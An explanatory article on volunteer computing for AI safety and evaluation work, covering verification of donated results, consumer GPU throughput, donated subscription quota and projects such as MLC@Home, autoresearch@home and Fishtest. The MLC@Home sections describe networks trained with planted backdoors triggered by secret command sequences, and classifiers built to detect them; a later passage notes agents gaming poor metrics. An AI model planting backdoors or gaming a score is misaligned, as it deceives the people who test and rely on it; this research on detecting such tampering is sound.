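# Volunteered Computing for AI Safety and Evaluation Research: Incentives and Verification

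## What is volunteer computing?

Volunteer computing uses the public's computers to run large scientific calculations. People install a program on their own desktops, laptops or phones, and it works through small pieces of a research project while the machine is otherwise idle. These people are called donors or volunteers. The project's server, which hands out tasks and collects results, is called the coordinator. Donors are not paid, but *Personal Volunteer Computing* (2018) notes that they may get public recognition in the form of points, usually called credit.

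Volunteer computing dates from the mid-1990s. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, which looks for very large prime numbers, started in January 1996, and astronomers, biologists, physicists and climate scientists have since set up their own projects. The main attraction is low cost to researchers. Donors pay for the hardware, electricity and internet connection, while researchers pay for a few servers and the staff to run them. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) estimates that a project delivering one petaFLOPS, or a million billion arithmetic operations per second, costs researchers about $100,000 a year, and that the same computing power from Amazon's cloud would cost $42 million a year. Cloud prices and hardware have changed a great deal since then, so this ratio of 420 to 1 is dated.

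In exchange, the researchers give up control. They do not know who the donors are, the machines differ in processor, memory and operating system, and any machine may go offline halfway through a task. Ryabinin and Gusev (2020), in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, planned for 5 to 20 percent of donated computers to fail at least once on an ordinary day, and estimated that ordinary internet links are a hundred to a thousand times slower than the connections inside a supercomputer. So volunteer computing works best for jobs that split into many independent pieces, where the number finished per week matters more than how soon any one comes back.

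AI safety researchers can use the same arrangement, and a few have tried. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, using many prompts or tasks. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download and run on their own machine. Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. Evaluating an open-weight model mostly involves repeating inference over a long list of prompts, which is easy to split into pieces. When a company keeps a model's parameters to itself, donors cannot run the model at home, but they may be able to lend the unused part of the allowance that comes with a paid AI subscription.

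### One work unit from start to finish

A work unit is one self-contained task sent to a donor's machine. For example, the SETI@home project sent out work units to search radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a splitter program cut the recordings by frequency into 256 narrow bands and by time into 107-second stretches. Each work unit contained one band over one stretch. A point in the sky typically took about 13 seconds to drift through the telescope's view, so consecutive stretches overlapped by about 20 seconds to ensure that each passage fell whole into at least one work unit. This overlap meant that the project sent out about a fifth of its data twice. Each work unit also carried a header with the time of the recording, the telescope's location and the other settings that the analysis needed,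 so the donor's machine could process it without any other piece.

The donor installs a program called a client. In BOINC, the general-purpose platform that SETI@home adopted in 2005, the client periodically contacts the coordinator, reports finished work, describes the machine it runs on and downloads new tasks that fit that machine. The client always opens the connection, so it works behind a household firewall. It downloads the research program along with the data, so the donor has to trust the project. BOINC therefore requires a digital signature on every program file. Anderson recommends that projects keep the signing key on a computer that is never connected to a network, so that an intruder who takes over the coordinator cannot send malicious software to thousands of homes.

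The client then runs the task at the lowest priority, so anything the owner does on the computer goes first. On a phone, it waits until the battery is full and the phone is plugged in, and it communicates only over Wi-Fi. Every few minutes, the client has the research program save its progress, so a shutdown loses minutes of work rather than the whole task. Anderson advises projects to aim for tasks of about an hour, partly to keep donors interested, but actual times vary widely. The most used Windows version of SETI@home's program took a median of nine minutes per work unit on an Nvidia graphics card, and the version for ordinary processors took more than two hours.

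When the task ends, the client uploads the output. If nothing arrives by the deadline, which can be several weeks away when nobody is waiting for the answer, the coordinator treats the task as lost and sends a new copy to another donor. Because a returned answer may be wrong, many projects use replication, which means sending the same work unit to several donors and comparing the results. A validator, a program on the coordinator, waits for a minimum number of answers, called the quorum, and accepts an answer if a strict majority of them agree on it. Another program, the assimilator, stores the accepted answer in the project's own database. Donors whose answers match it receive credit, even if their copy arrives after the decision. If the coordinator has collected a set number of answers without agreement, it marks the job as failed. Anderson included this rule to catch programs that give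 a different answer on each run, as many language models do.

### SETI@home, Folding@home and BOINC

SETI@home opened to the public in May 1999. About a year of worldwide press coverage followed, and participation peaked at around one million active donors before slowly declining. Korpela and colleagues count 350,000 active computers in 2006 and 140,000 in 2020, the year the project stopped sending out work. But its computing power rose over the same period, from about 0.1 to 0.6 petaFLOPS, because home computers got faster and many acquired graphics processors that could do scientific arithmetic. The search has found no confirmed signal, but it produced a list of 200 candidates, which the team is observing again with the FAST radio telescope in China.

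Folding@home has run since October 2000. It simulates how proteins fold and move, which helps researchers understand disease and design drugs. Its largest surge came with the COVID-19 pandemic. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, report growth from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months of 2020. They put the peak at 1.01 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a thousand petaFLOPS), five times the peak of the fastest conventional supercomputer at the time. The project's website gives a higher figure of 2.43 exaFLOPS for April 2020. Both figures are estimates, because a donor's machine contacts the server only when it starts and finishes a work unit. Much of the difference comes from the counting method. Zimmerman and colleagues counted the devices that appeared within three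 days and assumed that all of them were slow, while the website counts over a longer window. On 31 October 2025 the project's power was 12.9 or 24.8 petaFLOPS, depending on how one converts graphics-card operations, which is at most about a hundredth of the website's figure for April 2020.

BOINC, the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing, is a platform for volunteer computing projects. It gives research groups free software for running a coordinator, and it gives donors one client that can support several projects at once. Anderson's team at Berkeley began writing it in 2002, and the first project to use it started in 2004. *Personal Volunteer Computing* reports 175,000 active volunteers with 858,000 computers for early 2018. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov et al., 2021) reports more than 790,000 computers for 17 March 2020. By 13 August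 2026, BOINC had 25,314 active participants with 130,853 computers.

The numbers of people and machines have both fallen by about 85 percent in eight years. Computing power has fallen less, presumably because the remaining machines are newer. It was 22.6 petaFLOPS in early 2018, 41.5 in March 2020 and 15.2 in August 2026. These totals are also rough. Anderson gives about 700,000 devices across all volunteer projects in December 2018, fewer than the other count for BOINC alone a few months earlier.

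The two great surges, in 1999 and 2020, came from public attention that the projects could not have arranged. Anyone planning a new project now should start from the figures for 2025 and 2026, which show tens of thousands of people on BOINC, with about five computers each on average.

### Paid markets and federated learning

Volunteer computing differs from a paid computing market, where owners rent out their hardware. In a paid market, the buyer can refuse to pay for bad work, and the seller has a financial reason both to deliver and to cut corners. A volunteer project has no payment to withhold. A few schemes fall in between. Charity Engine enters BOINC donors in prize draws funded by customers who buy computing time, and Gridcoin issues a cryptocurrency in proportion to the work that BOINC donors do. Both schemes attach a cash value to credit, which the research projects themselves never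 did.

Federated learning also trains or runs software on many people's devices, but its purpose is to use the data on them. In a typical case, several parties want to train one model together on private records that none of them may share. Each device trains a local copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the parameter changes. Ryabinin and Gusev describe encryption that lets the server read the average of many devices' changes but no single device's. Such systems prioritize privacy, and Diskin and colleagues point out that they often leave most of the available computing power unused.

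Results are easier to check in volunteer computing than in federated learning. The project supplies the data and donors are interchangeable, so a coordinator that doubts a result can send the same work unit to another donor. In federated learning, only the original participant holds the data, so the coordinator cannot simply have someone else repeat the calculation.

### How a returned result can be false

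Anderson attributes wrong results to malfunctioning hardware and to malicious volunteers who substitute false answers. The malicious volunteers can be divided further into cheats, who want credit without doing the work, and saboteurs, who want the answer itself to be wrong. A defence that works well against one of these three sources of false results can be useless against another.

Wrong results are usually honest errors. Korpela and colleagues attribute them to overheated processors, chips that owners had run above their rated speed, and bugs in particular versions of the program. Ordinary graphics cards can also corrupt data in memory without any visible sign. *Hard Data on Soft Errors* (2009) tested more than 20,000 computers supplied by Folding@home donors and detected memory errors in two-thirds of the graphics cards.

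Two machines that are working correctly can return different but equally valid answers, because processors and mathematical libraries round numbers slightly differently and the differences add up over a long calculation. SETI@home therefore treated two answers as equal if their frequencies agreed within 0.1 hertz and quantities such as signal power agreed within one percent.

Honest donors don't try to hide faults, so the checks on their work don't need to be secret or strict. A project can allow a sensible tolerance when comparing results, repeat a run on another machine, or check that a simulation conserved energy. A second run helps catch random faults, which seldom produce the same wrong answer twice. Bugs are harder to catch because every machine running the faulty version may make the same mistake, in which case the results all agree but are wrong.

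Some SETI@home donors altered the software to claim credit for jobs they had never performed, although the only reward was a place on a leader board. Altered software doesn't by itself prove cheating, because BOINC lets donors compile their own versions, and SETI@home adopted many of the faster ones. The remedy for cheating is to make faking a result take as much computing as doing the work, and to grant credit only after a check. Anderson gives the example of a project that tests whether numbers are prime. The answer is nearly always no, so a cheat who always replies "no" will usually be right and get credit without doing the work. Anderson's solution is to have the program also return some values from the middle of the calculation, which nobody can supply without having done it.

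None of this stops a saboteur, who wants a false answer on the record, does not care about credit and may be willing to do the computation. They can run the work unit properly, note the true answer and the intermediate values, and then change the part that matters. BOINC also checks a machine less often as its record of verified answers grows, so a saboteur can return correct answers for months before submitting a false one. Anderson maintains that this scheme keeps the overall rate of accepted errors low even with malicious donors. The overall rate was what mattered for SETI@home, which collected about 12 billion detections, but in an evaluation, a handful of false answers about whether a model will help with a dangerous task could reverse the finding.

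Motives also differ, since hardly anyone stood to gain from a missed radio signal, while a model's developer or a competitor may care a good deal about how the model scores. To guard against sabotage, a coordinator needs to use checks that donors cannot predict, compare results from unconnected donors, and recompute any result on which a conclusion rests. The tolerance that protects honest donors also needs to be set carefully, because a saboteur can shift an answer by any amount within it.

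## Which alignment and evaluation work can run on donated machines?

Much safety research could not use donated machines even if every donor were honest. Home computers are unreliable and have slow connections, and how much this matters depends on the kind of computing. *Using BOINC for AI* (Anderson, 2025) discusses training, real-time inference and offline bulk inference separately.

Training one large model is the hardest work to run on donated machines. A model of about a billion parameters fits in a typical home computer's memory, but a much larger one has to be divided among machines. So does the training data, which for Meta's Llama 3 came to 60 terabytes. Home computers also differ in speed by orders of magnitude, so if every machine must finish a step before the next begins, the fast ones spend most of their time waiting. Diskin and colleagues found that with several hundred active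 volunteers, at least one had network trouble in most training steps.

Real-time inference means answering a prompt while somebody waits, as a chatbot does. Anderson thinks volunteers would be useful here only if prompts arrived fast enough to keep thousands of computers busy, since otherwise a data centre is easier.

Offline bulk inference means running many queries through a model when nobody is waiting for any particular answer. Anderson's example is a model that screens hundreds of millions of molecules for possible drugs. An evaluation has the same structure, with test prompts in place of molecules. Anderson still expects AI applications to need more research and development, but BOINC now supports Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Researchers can submit these containers from a web page through BOINC Central, a project at Berkeley, without running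 a coordinator.

### What the task has to be like

As in any volunteer computing project, the job must split into independent pieces, and the researcher must be able to wait for late results. Each piece must run on one machine, so a language model has to fit in the memory of one home graphics card. The data sent back and forth must be small relative to the amount of computation. The pieces must contain nothing secret or hazardous, because donors can read anything on their own machines. Encrypting the prompts doesn't help, since the donor's machine has to decrypt them to run the model.

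Language-model evaluations require little data transfer apart from downloading the model. An answer of 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) is roughly 8 kilobytes of text, but the model may be a 25-gigabyte download, which takes a little over an hour at 50 megabits per second. A coordinator should therefore give each donor many work units that use the same model.

### Which models fit on a home graphics card

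Researchers usually publish a model with two bytes per parameter. At that size, Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026 for local use, takes up about 60 gigabytes, while Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. The usual solution is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits but loses some accuracy. vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM software, lists a mostly 4-bit version of 25.4 gigabytes, which runs on a single RTX 5090 and fills 28.8 gigabytes of the card's memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, is slightly smaller, and Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B* offers compressed versions for home use.

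Many donors will have cheaper cards. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) ran Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on an RTX 5060 Ti, a card with 16 gigabytes of memory that cost about $500.

These models are weaker than the best closed ones, but not by as much as their size suggests. The research group Epoch AI found that models able to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025. It cautions that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks.

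Quantization is a problem for evaluation because the researcher tests a compressed version of the model. Knoop and Holtmann compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of models on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and common sense. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B lost about two percentage points on each test, and Google's Gemma3-12B lost between two and four. They didn't measure refusals, honesty or any other safety behaviour, which may shift by a different amount. A loss of this size matters less for comparing two wordings of a prompt on the same compressed model than for publishing a score for the model as its developer released it.

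The 4-bit version in vLLM's guide runs efficiently only on Nvidia's Blackwell generation of cards, so donors with older cards would need a file in a different format. A coordinator who lets each donor use whatever fits will be averaging results from several slightly different models. It seems better to use one version throughout, accept fewer donors, and rerun a sample of the prompts on the uncompressed model in the lab.

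### Safety work that meets the conditions

Evaluations of open-weight models suit donated machines best. A researcher might want to know how often a model flatters the user, or whether it behaves differently when the prompt hints that it is being tested. Models choose their words partly at random, so the researcher runs each prompt several times with different random seeds. Each run can go to a different donor. The number of runs grows quickly when the researcher also varies the wording, the system instructions and the model.

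Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a network, sometimes train many small networks that differ only in their starting values or their data, to find out which internal structures recur. This avoids the problems of training one large model, because each network fits on one machine and the machines never need to communicate. The volunteer project MLC@Home has worked this way.

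Repeated multi-agent simulations can also run on donated machines if each simulation stays on one machine. Suppose five agents running the same model bargain over a shared resource for fifty rounds. Each round depends on the earlier ones, so the rounds can't be split among donors, but one complete run makes a natural work unit, and all five agents can share one copy of the model on the GPU. Generation slows as the transcripts get longer. On an RTX 5090, Knoop and Holtmann measured 411 output tokens per second from Qwen3-8B with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and 232 with prompts of about 16,000. If the agents also write and run code, the coordinator should confine them to a container without internet access, since the machine belongs to somebody else.

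### Safety work that does not

Donated machines cannot run closed frontier models, and very large open-weight models do not fit in a single machine's memory. A model with 400 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, which requires seven RTX 5090s. Volunteers could in principle split such a model across several homes, but each token would then require several transfers over household internet connections.

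Test questions sent to donated machines can't be kept confidential, because any donor can post them online. Later models may then train on them, so a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. A project could write new questions for each round and treat them as public afterwards, but it could not then compare new models with old ones on the same hidden test.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are a worse fit for donated machines, because the answers can do harm as well as the questions. If an evaluation asks whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon and the model gives a good answer, the coordinator has given that answer to a stranger, who may have signed up to get it. Refusal tests built from public prompts are a borderline case, because a refusal is harmless but a model that complies writes harmful text to the donor's disk.

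These exclusions rule out work on the newest models and their most dangerous abilities, which are much of what worries people most about AI. The work left for donated machines is mainly research on how language models behave in general, using models that resemble the frontier models of about a year ago.

### How many donor-nights an evaluation takes

An evaluation with 10,000 prompts, 5 samples per prompt and 2,000 output tokens per sample generates 100 million tokens. At 100 tokens per second, that takes one machine about 278 hours, or 35 nights of 8 hours. If the coordinator sends every work unit to three donors to compare their answers, the total rises to about 104 machine-nights. Anderson advises aiming for tasks of about an hour, so each work unit would hold 180 answers and return less than two megabytes of text.

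The assumed speed is reasonable for a card that handles one prompt at a time. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) reports speeds from about 56 to 446 tokens per second for a range of models on an RTX 5080. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports 57 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model and 329 for a half-billion-parameter model on the older and cheaper RTX 4060 Ti.

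A donor's card can produce more tokens per second by batching, which means working on several prompts together. To produce one token, the card has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from its memory. An RTX 5090 reads at most 1.8 terabytes per second, so it can read a 25-gigabyte model about 70 times per second. That limits it to about 70 tokens per second for a single prompt, and vLLM measured 68.8. With batching, each pass through the parameters produces one token for every prompt in the batch. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports 63.9 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 for one prompt and 501 in total for eight together, nearly eight times as many.

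Each prompt in a batch needs working memory for all its text so far, and *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that throughput levels off as this memory fills up, especially with long texts. On the RTX 5060 Ti, Knoop and Holtmann got 264 tokens per second from Qwen3-8B with 8 requests at once, 366 with 16, 409 with 32 and 411 with 64. At 64, a request waited an average of 37 seconds for its first token, which is too long for a chatbot but does not matter for an evaluation running overnight.

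Speculative decoding speeds up generation further by having a small draft model propose a block of tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. LMSYS fitted an 18-gigabyte version of Muse Glimmer and its 5-gigabyte draft model on one RTX 5090. vLLM's larger version and the draft model ran out of memory on one card and needed a second.

| Model and card | How it runs | Tokens per second | Hours for 100 million tokens | Nights of 8 hours | Nights if run three times |
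|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | One prompt at a time | 100 | 278 | 35 | 104 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, RTX 5090 (LMSYS) | One prompt at a time | 64 | 435 | 54 | 163 |
| Same | One prompt, speculative decoding | 236 | 118 | 15 | 44 |
| Same | Eight prompts together | 501 | 55 | 7 | 21 |
| Same | Eight prompts, speculative decoding | 1,452 | 19 | 2.4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, RTX 5060 Ti (Knoop and Holtmann) | Eight prompts together | 264 | 105 | 13 | 39 |

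These speeds were measured under test conditions. The hours also depend on the length of the answers. A model that reasons at length could easily use 10,000 tokens where the example allows 2,000, which would multiply the hours by five. Other home machines are much slower. LMSYS measured 15 tokens per second for a compressed Muse Glimmer on an Apple M5 Pro, or 53 when running eight prompts at once.

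The last two columns also rely on the assumption that comparing three copies of an answer is informative, which may not be true for Muse Glimmer. In a vLLM test, the model gave answers of 70, 80 and 86 tokens when sent the same request several times with a fixed seed and the randomness turned off.

With batching and speculative decoding, a researcher who owns one RTX 5090 could finish the example in under a day. Volunteers become useful when the job is perhaps a hundred times larger, such as ten models under ten conditions. That would take the researcher's card about 80 days, while a hundred donors with similar cards could finish it in three nights, or just over a week if every work unit ran three times.

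### Donating unused subscription quota

People who pay for an AI subscription can donate access to a closed frontier model, which home graphics cards cannot provide. Anthropic's Claude plans limit use over a five-hour window and over a week, and unused quota expires. Imbue's *Use your unused Claude tokens for good* (2026) puts the loss at 40 percent of a typical day's five-hour quota, but does not explain where the figure comes from.

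In July 2026, the software company Imbue published a way to use up a subscriber's unused quota. A script on the subscriber's computer checks the quota every ten minutes. It starts a Claude agent if the subscriber has used less than 80 percent of the current five-hour window and is far enough behind an even pace for the week. The script leaves a margin of about 30 percent for the subscriber's own work early in the week and reduces it to zero by the end. One Imbue engineer used the method to repair the company's software tests and got nine sets of changes accepted in a day.

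Imbue also announced a plan with Dr. Sinnott-Armstrong of the Fred Hutch Cancer Center to let users donate expiring quota to genetics research with one command. In July the company was still preparing this and invited researchers in other sciences to get in touch. It did not mention an AI safety project.

Safety researchers could use such donations to study the closed model itself or to have it do research work, such as drafting test questions, reading transcripts for signs of deception or repeating published experiments. The donations could be worth a lot. At the January 2026 prices that Knoop and Holtmann list, 100 million output tokens cost $40 from GPT-5 nano, which they consider comparable to the open models they tested, and $2,500 from Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model. But a subscription usually gives access through an application that adds its own instructions and tools, so an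 evaluation would partly measure the application. The coordinator would also struggle to check that the donor had used the stated model.

The providers' terms rule out the simplest design, in which donors give a project their logins. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* both forbid subscribers from sharing login details or making an account available to anyone else. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, the rules for its programming agent Claude Code, also bars outside developers from collecting subscribers' credentials or using those credentials to route requests on users' behalf.

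It is less clear whether Anthropic's terms allow a design like Imbue's, in which donors run the agent on their own computers under their own accounts. Anthropic lets people sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code with their own subscription. Its consumer terms prohibit automated access unless Anthropic explicitly permits it, but Claude Code has a mode that runs without a person present. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, such use still counts against ordinary subscription limits. Anthropic had planned to bill it separately from 15 June 2026 but paused the change. If Anthropic revives the plan, much of the idle quota could become unavailable for this purpose.

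Anthropic sets its limits on the assumption of "ordinary, individual usage" but does not define the phrase there. Using spare quota to fix one's own software seems to qualify, but using an account to run a stranger's task list every night may not, and it could also count as making the account available to others.

Safety projects carry risks that genetics projects do not. Subscribers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, so a donor who runs prompts designed to provoke harmful answers could lose theirs. Anthropic's consumer terms also restrict using the service to develop or train AI models, which may rule out training a safety classifier on the donated outputs. A project should get written permission from the provider before it asks anyone to donate quota.

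A researcher who has to ask the provider anyway may do better to ask for access directly. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding support for scientists* that it would offer scientists 10,000 free or discounted one-year subscriptions, in addition to its existing programme of free credits for research projects.

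## What have volunteer AI research projects achieved?

Few researchers have tried to study AI safety on donated machines. The largest attempt was MLC@Home (Machine Learning Comprehension at Home), which ran from July 2020 to October 2022 and was the first BOINC project devoted to machine learning research. John Clemens, a part-time doctoral student at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, built it and ran it almost alone while holding a full-time job.

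Clemens wanted to know how much one can learn about a neural network from its parameters, without running it. This matters for safety because someone who tampers with a network's training can plant a backdoor, also called a trojan, that makes the network misbehave only when the input contains a secret trigger. Ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors because the testers don't know the trigger. If tampering leaves a trace in the parameters, an inspector could find the backdoor without having to guess the trigger.

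### MLC@Home's experiment

To look for such a trace, Clemens needed thousands of networks that differed only in how they had been trained. *MLDS* (Clemens, 2021) describes three sets. For the first, donors' computers trained networks of 4,364 parameters to imitate five simple imaginary machines. Each machine takes in eight on-off signals and outputs eight more, which depend on the earlier inputs. The second set used the same machines with a backdoor that inverted the next three outputs after a particular sequence of three commands. The third set had larger networks, of 136,846 parameters, which imitated 100 randomly generated machines.

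In each work unit, the donor's computer downloaded recorded inputs and outputs from one machine and trained a network until its loss, a measure of error, fell below 0.00001 on examples held back from training. The computer then uploaded the network, and the server tested it again on examples that the donor's computer did not have. The server also tested the backdoored networks on sequences containing the trigger. Comparing copies from several donors would not have verified the work, because two equally good networks can have very different parameters.

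By April 2021, more than 2,200 donors with 8,000 computers had trained over 750,000 networks and were finishing more than two a minute. The third set reached a million networks that July. MLC@Home's website lists a final total of 1.85 million, including 750,000 small image classifiers in a fourth set, most of them with backdoors. MLC@Home's *Project status* (2024) reports that 4,219 people had earned credit by the end.

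### What the networks showed

Clemens first asked whether a network's parameters could be used to identify what it was trained on. With five possible machines, the best classifiers identified the right one almost every time. With the 100 random machines, the best classifier was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing.

He then tested for backdoors. For each of the five machines, he trained six standard classifiers on 800 clean and 800 backdoored networks and tested them on 200 more of each kind, so guessing would be right half the time.

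| Machine | Least accurate of six classifiers | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| SingleDirect | 81% | 100% |
| EightBit | 78% | 99% |
| SimpleXOR | 85% | 99% |
| Parity | 55% | 71% |
| SingleInvert | 48% | 55% |

Clemens describes this as high accuracy for four of the five machines, but by his figures it was high for only three. The classifiers did somewhat better than chance on Parity and no better than chance on SingleInvert, a failure Clemens does not explain. He used the classifiers' default settings, so a more careful attempt might do better.

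The test was also easier than a real inspection. The classifier had seen hundreds of examples of the same machine with the same kind of backdoor, but someone inspecting a downloaded model will rarely have any example of what the attacker did. The networks in the backdoor test were tiny compared with a language model that fits on a home graphics card, which has more than a million times as many parameters.

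Later work supports the basic idea and shows where it fails. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites Clemens among the earlier attempts and tests a similar detector on models from TrojAI, a US government research programme that ran backdoor-detection contests. The detector's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen tampered model above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.89 or higher in five of six contest rounds, but 0.52 in the sixth, because the test models contained different triggers from the models it had learned on. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives 0.76 for another form of weight analysis in a difficult object-detection round, so researchers have made some progress on the harder cases.

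Huster and colleagues also suspect that backdoors are hard to see in a network with much more capacity than its task needs, because the spare capacity can conceal them. If they are right, large language models may be among the hardest to inspect this way.

No published finding seems to have depended on having a million networks, though that many may yet help somebody with a different question. The detector generally needed about 50 example models per architecture, and when Huster and colleagues wanted extra networks with controlled triggers, they trained 400 themselves. Clemens had already seen clear clusters with 500 networks of each kind. Most of the scientific value therefore came from the first few thousand donated networks.

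### Why MLC@Home closed

MLC@Home had enough people donating computer time, but it lacked collaborators and funding. Clemens asked for scientific collaborators, programmers and system administrators in *MLC@Home* (Clemens, 2021), a talk to the BOINC workshop that April. In July he set a goal of bringing in at least one other machine learning project within a year. In the discussion under MLC@Home's *TMIM Notes* of July 2021, he said other researchers had not joined because they were graduate students who needed funding, which MLC@Home could not offer. A grant had paid for the server, which he ran on his home internet connection.

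Work on the software took much of the time that might have gone into research. In its first year, MLC@Home released 47 versions of its program to cover different processors, graphics cards and operating systems. In July 2021, the project spent two and a half weeks on a new Windows version that crashed when it ran, and donors ran out of work several times while they waited. By April 2022, according to *Spring 2022 MLC Project Update* (pianoman, 2022), the administrator had no time to maintain the graphics-card version and advised donors who used it to support other projects.

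Later that year, MLC@Home announced that work would be irregular for several months. Donors were finishing each new batch in a few days and filling the server's disk. The project could not both analyse results and prepare new experiments. It could have kept donors busy by making more networks of the third kind, but judged that this would have little scientific value.

Donors disagreed about that decision. On the MLC@Home forum, one donor with 225,383 credits asked how to close their account because they didn't want to wait for someone to finish a thesis. Another assigned a graphics card to the project again and said the work was worth little without analysis.

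The project closed in October 2022. BOINC Projects' wiki article *MLC@Home* lists the reasons given in the closing announcement: the four datasets were finished, papers needed to be written, and researchers with new experiments to run were hard to find. The article adds that some of the image networks planned for the fourth dataset turned out to be quick enough to train without volunteers. In August 2025 the administrator reported no interest in continuing and began permanently shutting down the BOINC side. The datasets are still public, and the largest is a 1.3-terabyte download. The wiki lists only one paper on them from the project itself, *MLDS*.

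So a new project will probably need one person to keep producing questions worth answering and another to maintain the software, though one person could do both for about two years.

### REE and Axiom

Two smaller projects were active in 2026. One, run by its author Daniel Golden, is the Reflective-Ethical Engine (REE), a proposed design for AI agents in which harming others leaves a lasting penalty that affects the agent's later choices, even when the harmful choice was the right one. Volunteers' computers train small neural networks in the background and upload a results file to a public GitHub repository. Anyone can read the experiment scripts before running them.

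To share results, a donor must ask for write access to the project's GitHub organisation, which REE says it usually grants within 24 hours. This lets the project collect results simply, without running a coordinator like BOINC's. But a donor with write access may be able to change other people's files, unless the project restricts this. GitHub keeps a history, so the project could undo such a change if somebody noticed it. Approving donors one by one also works better for a few dozen people than for thousands.

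In April 2026, REE reported that a stripped-down version of its agent had learned to move around, avoid harm and collect resources. The agent met all three of the experiment's criteria in each of three runs with different random seeds, and earned about 4.5 times the reward of random behaviour. This version left out deliberation, goal evaluation and the mechanism for committing to a plan. The result shows that the basic learning loop works in a simple setting, but does not test the main ethical claim. It is unclear how many donors have taken part.

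Axiom Distributed AI ran from 23 January to 21 March 2026. It used BOINC to train a network by Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units when they are active at the same time. It had no stated safety aim. BOINC Projects' *Axiom Distributed AI* reports a total of 94 users, 65 of them active a week before the project ended, and a combined speed of 5.4 teraFLOPS, which is less than the nominal peak of one mid-range gaming graphics card. BOINC's publications database lists no paper from the project.

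Most unusually, Axiom used a language model as a kind of principal investigator. The model helped design experiments, send out work, review the answers and decide how much credit each donor got. Such a system might have helped with the shortage that stopped MLC@Home, but Axiom closed before anyone could judge whether its experiments were any good. Users of the BOINC forum doubted its scientific value while it was still running.

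### autoresearch@home

A much busier project began in March 2026, after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program called autoresearch. In this program, an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short experiment, and keeps the change if the model improves. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster.

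autoresearch@home let many people's agents work on the problem together. According to its launch post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, each donor supplies an agent and a graphics card. The agent reads the best result so far, proposes a change, tests it on the donor's card and publishes the outcome. If the change beats the record, it becomes the starting point for everyone else's agents. Failures go into the shared memory too, so that other agents can learn from them.

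The project grew to more than 80 agents and over 2,300 experiments in four days, according to *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights*, a post by the publisher Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing. The post also gives 276 experiments for Karpathy's own two-day run, far fewer than Kahn's figure of 700, so it may describe a different run or have unreliable numbers. On a similar network run by the company Hyperspace, 35 agents completed 333 experiments in one night, according to VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI*.

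This is capabilities research, which makes language models better or cheaper to train but does not study whether they are safe. People who worry about AI systems improving other AI systems might well prefer that donors not support it. But it is the best evidence so far that volunteers will lend agents as well as hardware, and that the agents can keep such a project supplied with experiments.

Its results come quickly but need more checking. adlrocha notes in *Auto-research* that some of Karpathy's gains from one session did not appear in the next. When hundreds of changes are tried on the same test data, some will also score well by luck. One Hacker News reader tried to look at an agent's code changes and found that the links led to missing pages.

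The method also depends on having a single number that a machine can measure quickly, such as training loss. Safety researchers have a few such numbers, like the share of backdoored networks that a detector catches, and agents on donated machines could try to improve those. A model's honesty is much harder to reduce to one score, and an agent that optimizes a poor score will find ways to raise it without making the model more honest.

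### Fishtest

The longest-running example of unpaid evaluation comes from chess. Since 2013, volunteers have tested proposed changes to Stockfish, a free chess program, by running billions of games on a network called Fishtest. Stockfish is far stronger than any human player, so nobody can tell by reading a change whether it helps, and the developers have to measure its effect.

A test is a match between two versions of Stockfish, one with the change and one without. Donors' computers download the source code, build both versions and play them against each other. The versions play each opening twice with colours swapped, so neither benefits from a favourable start. A change normally has to pass two tests, the first with about 10 seconds per side for the whole game plus a tenth of a second per move, and the second with about a minute per side.

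The tests need so many games because most useful changes are tiny. A new version that is two points stronger on the Elo scale, the usual rating system in chess, should score about 50.29 percent against the old one. If half the games are draws, it takes about 163,000 games to distinguish that score from no gain, with a 5 percent risk of error each way.

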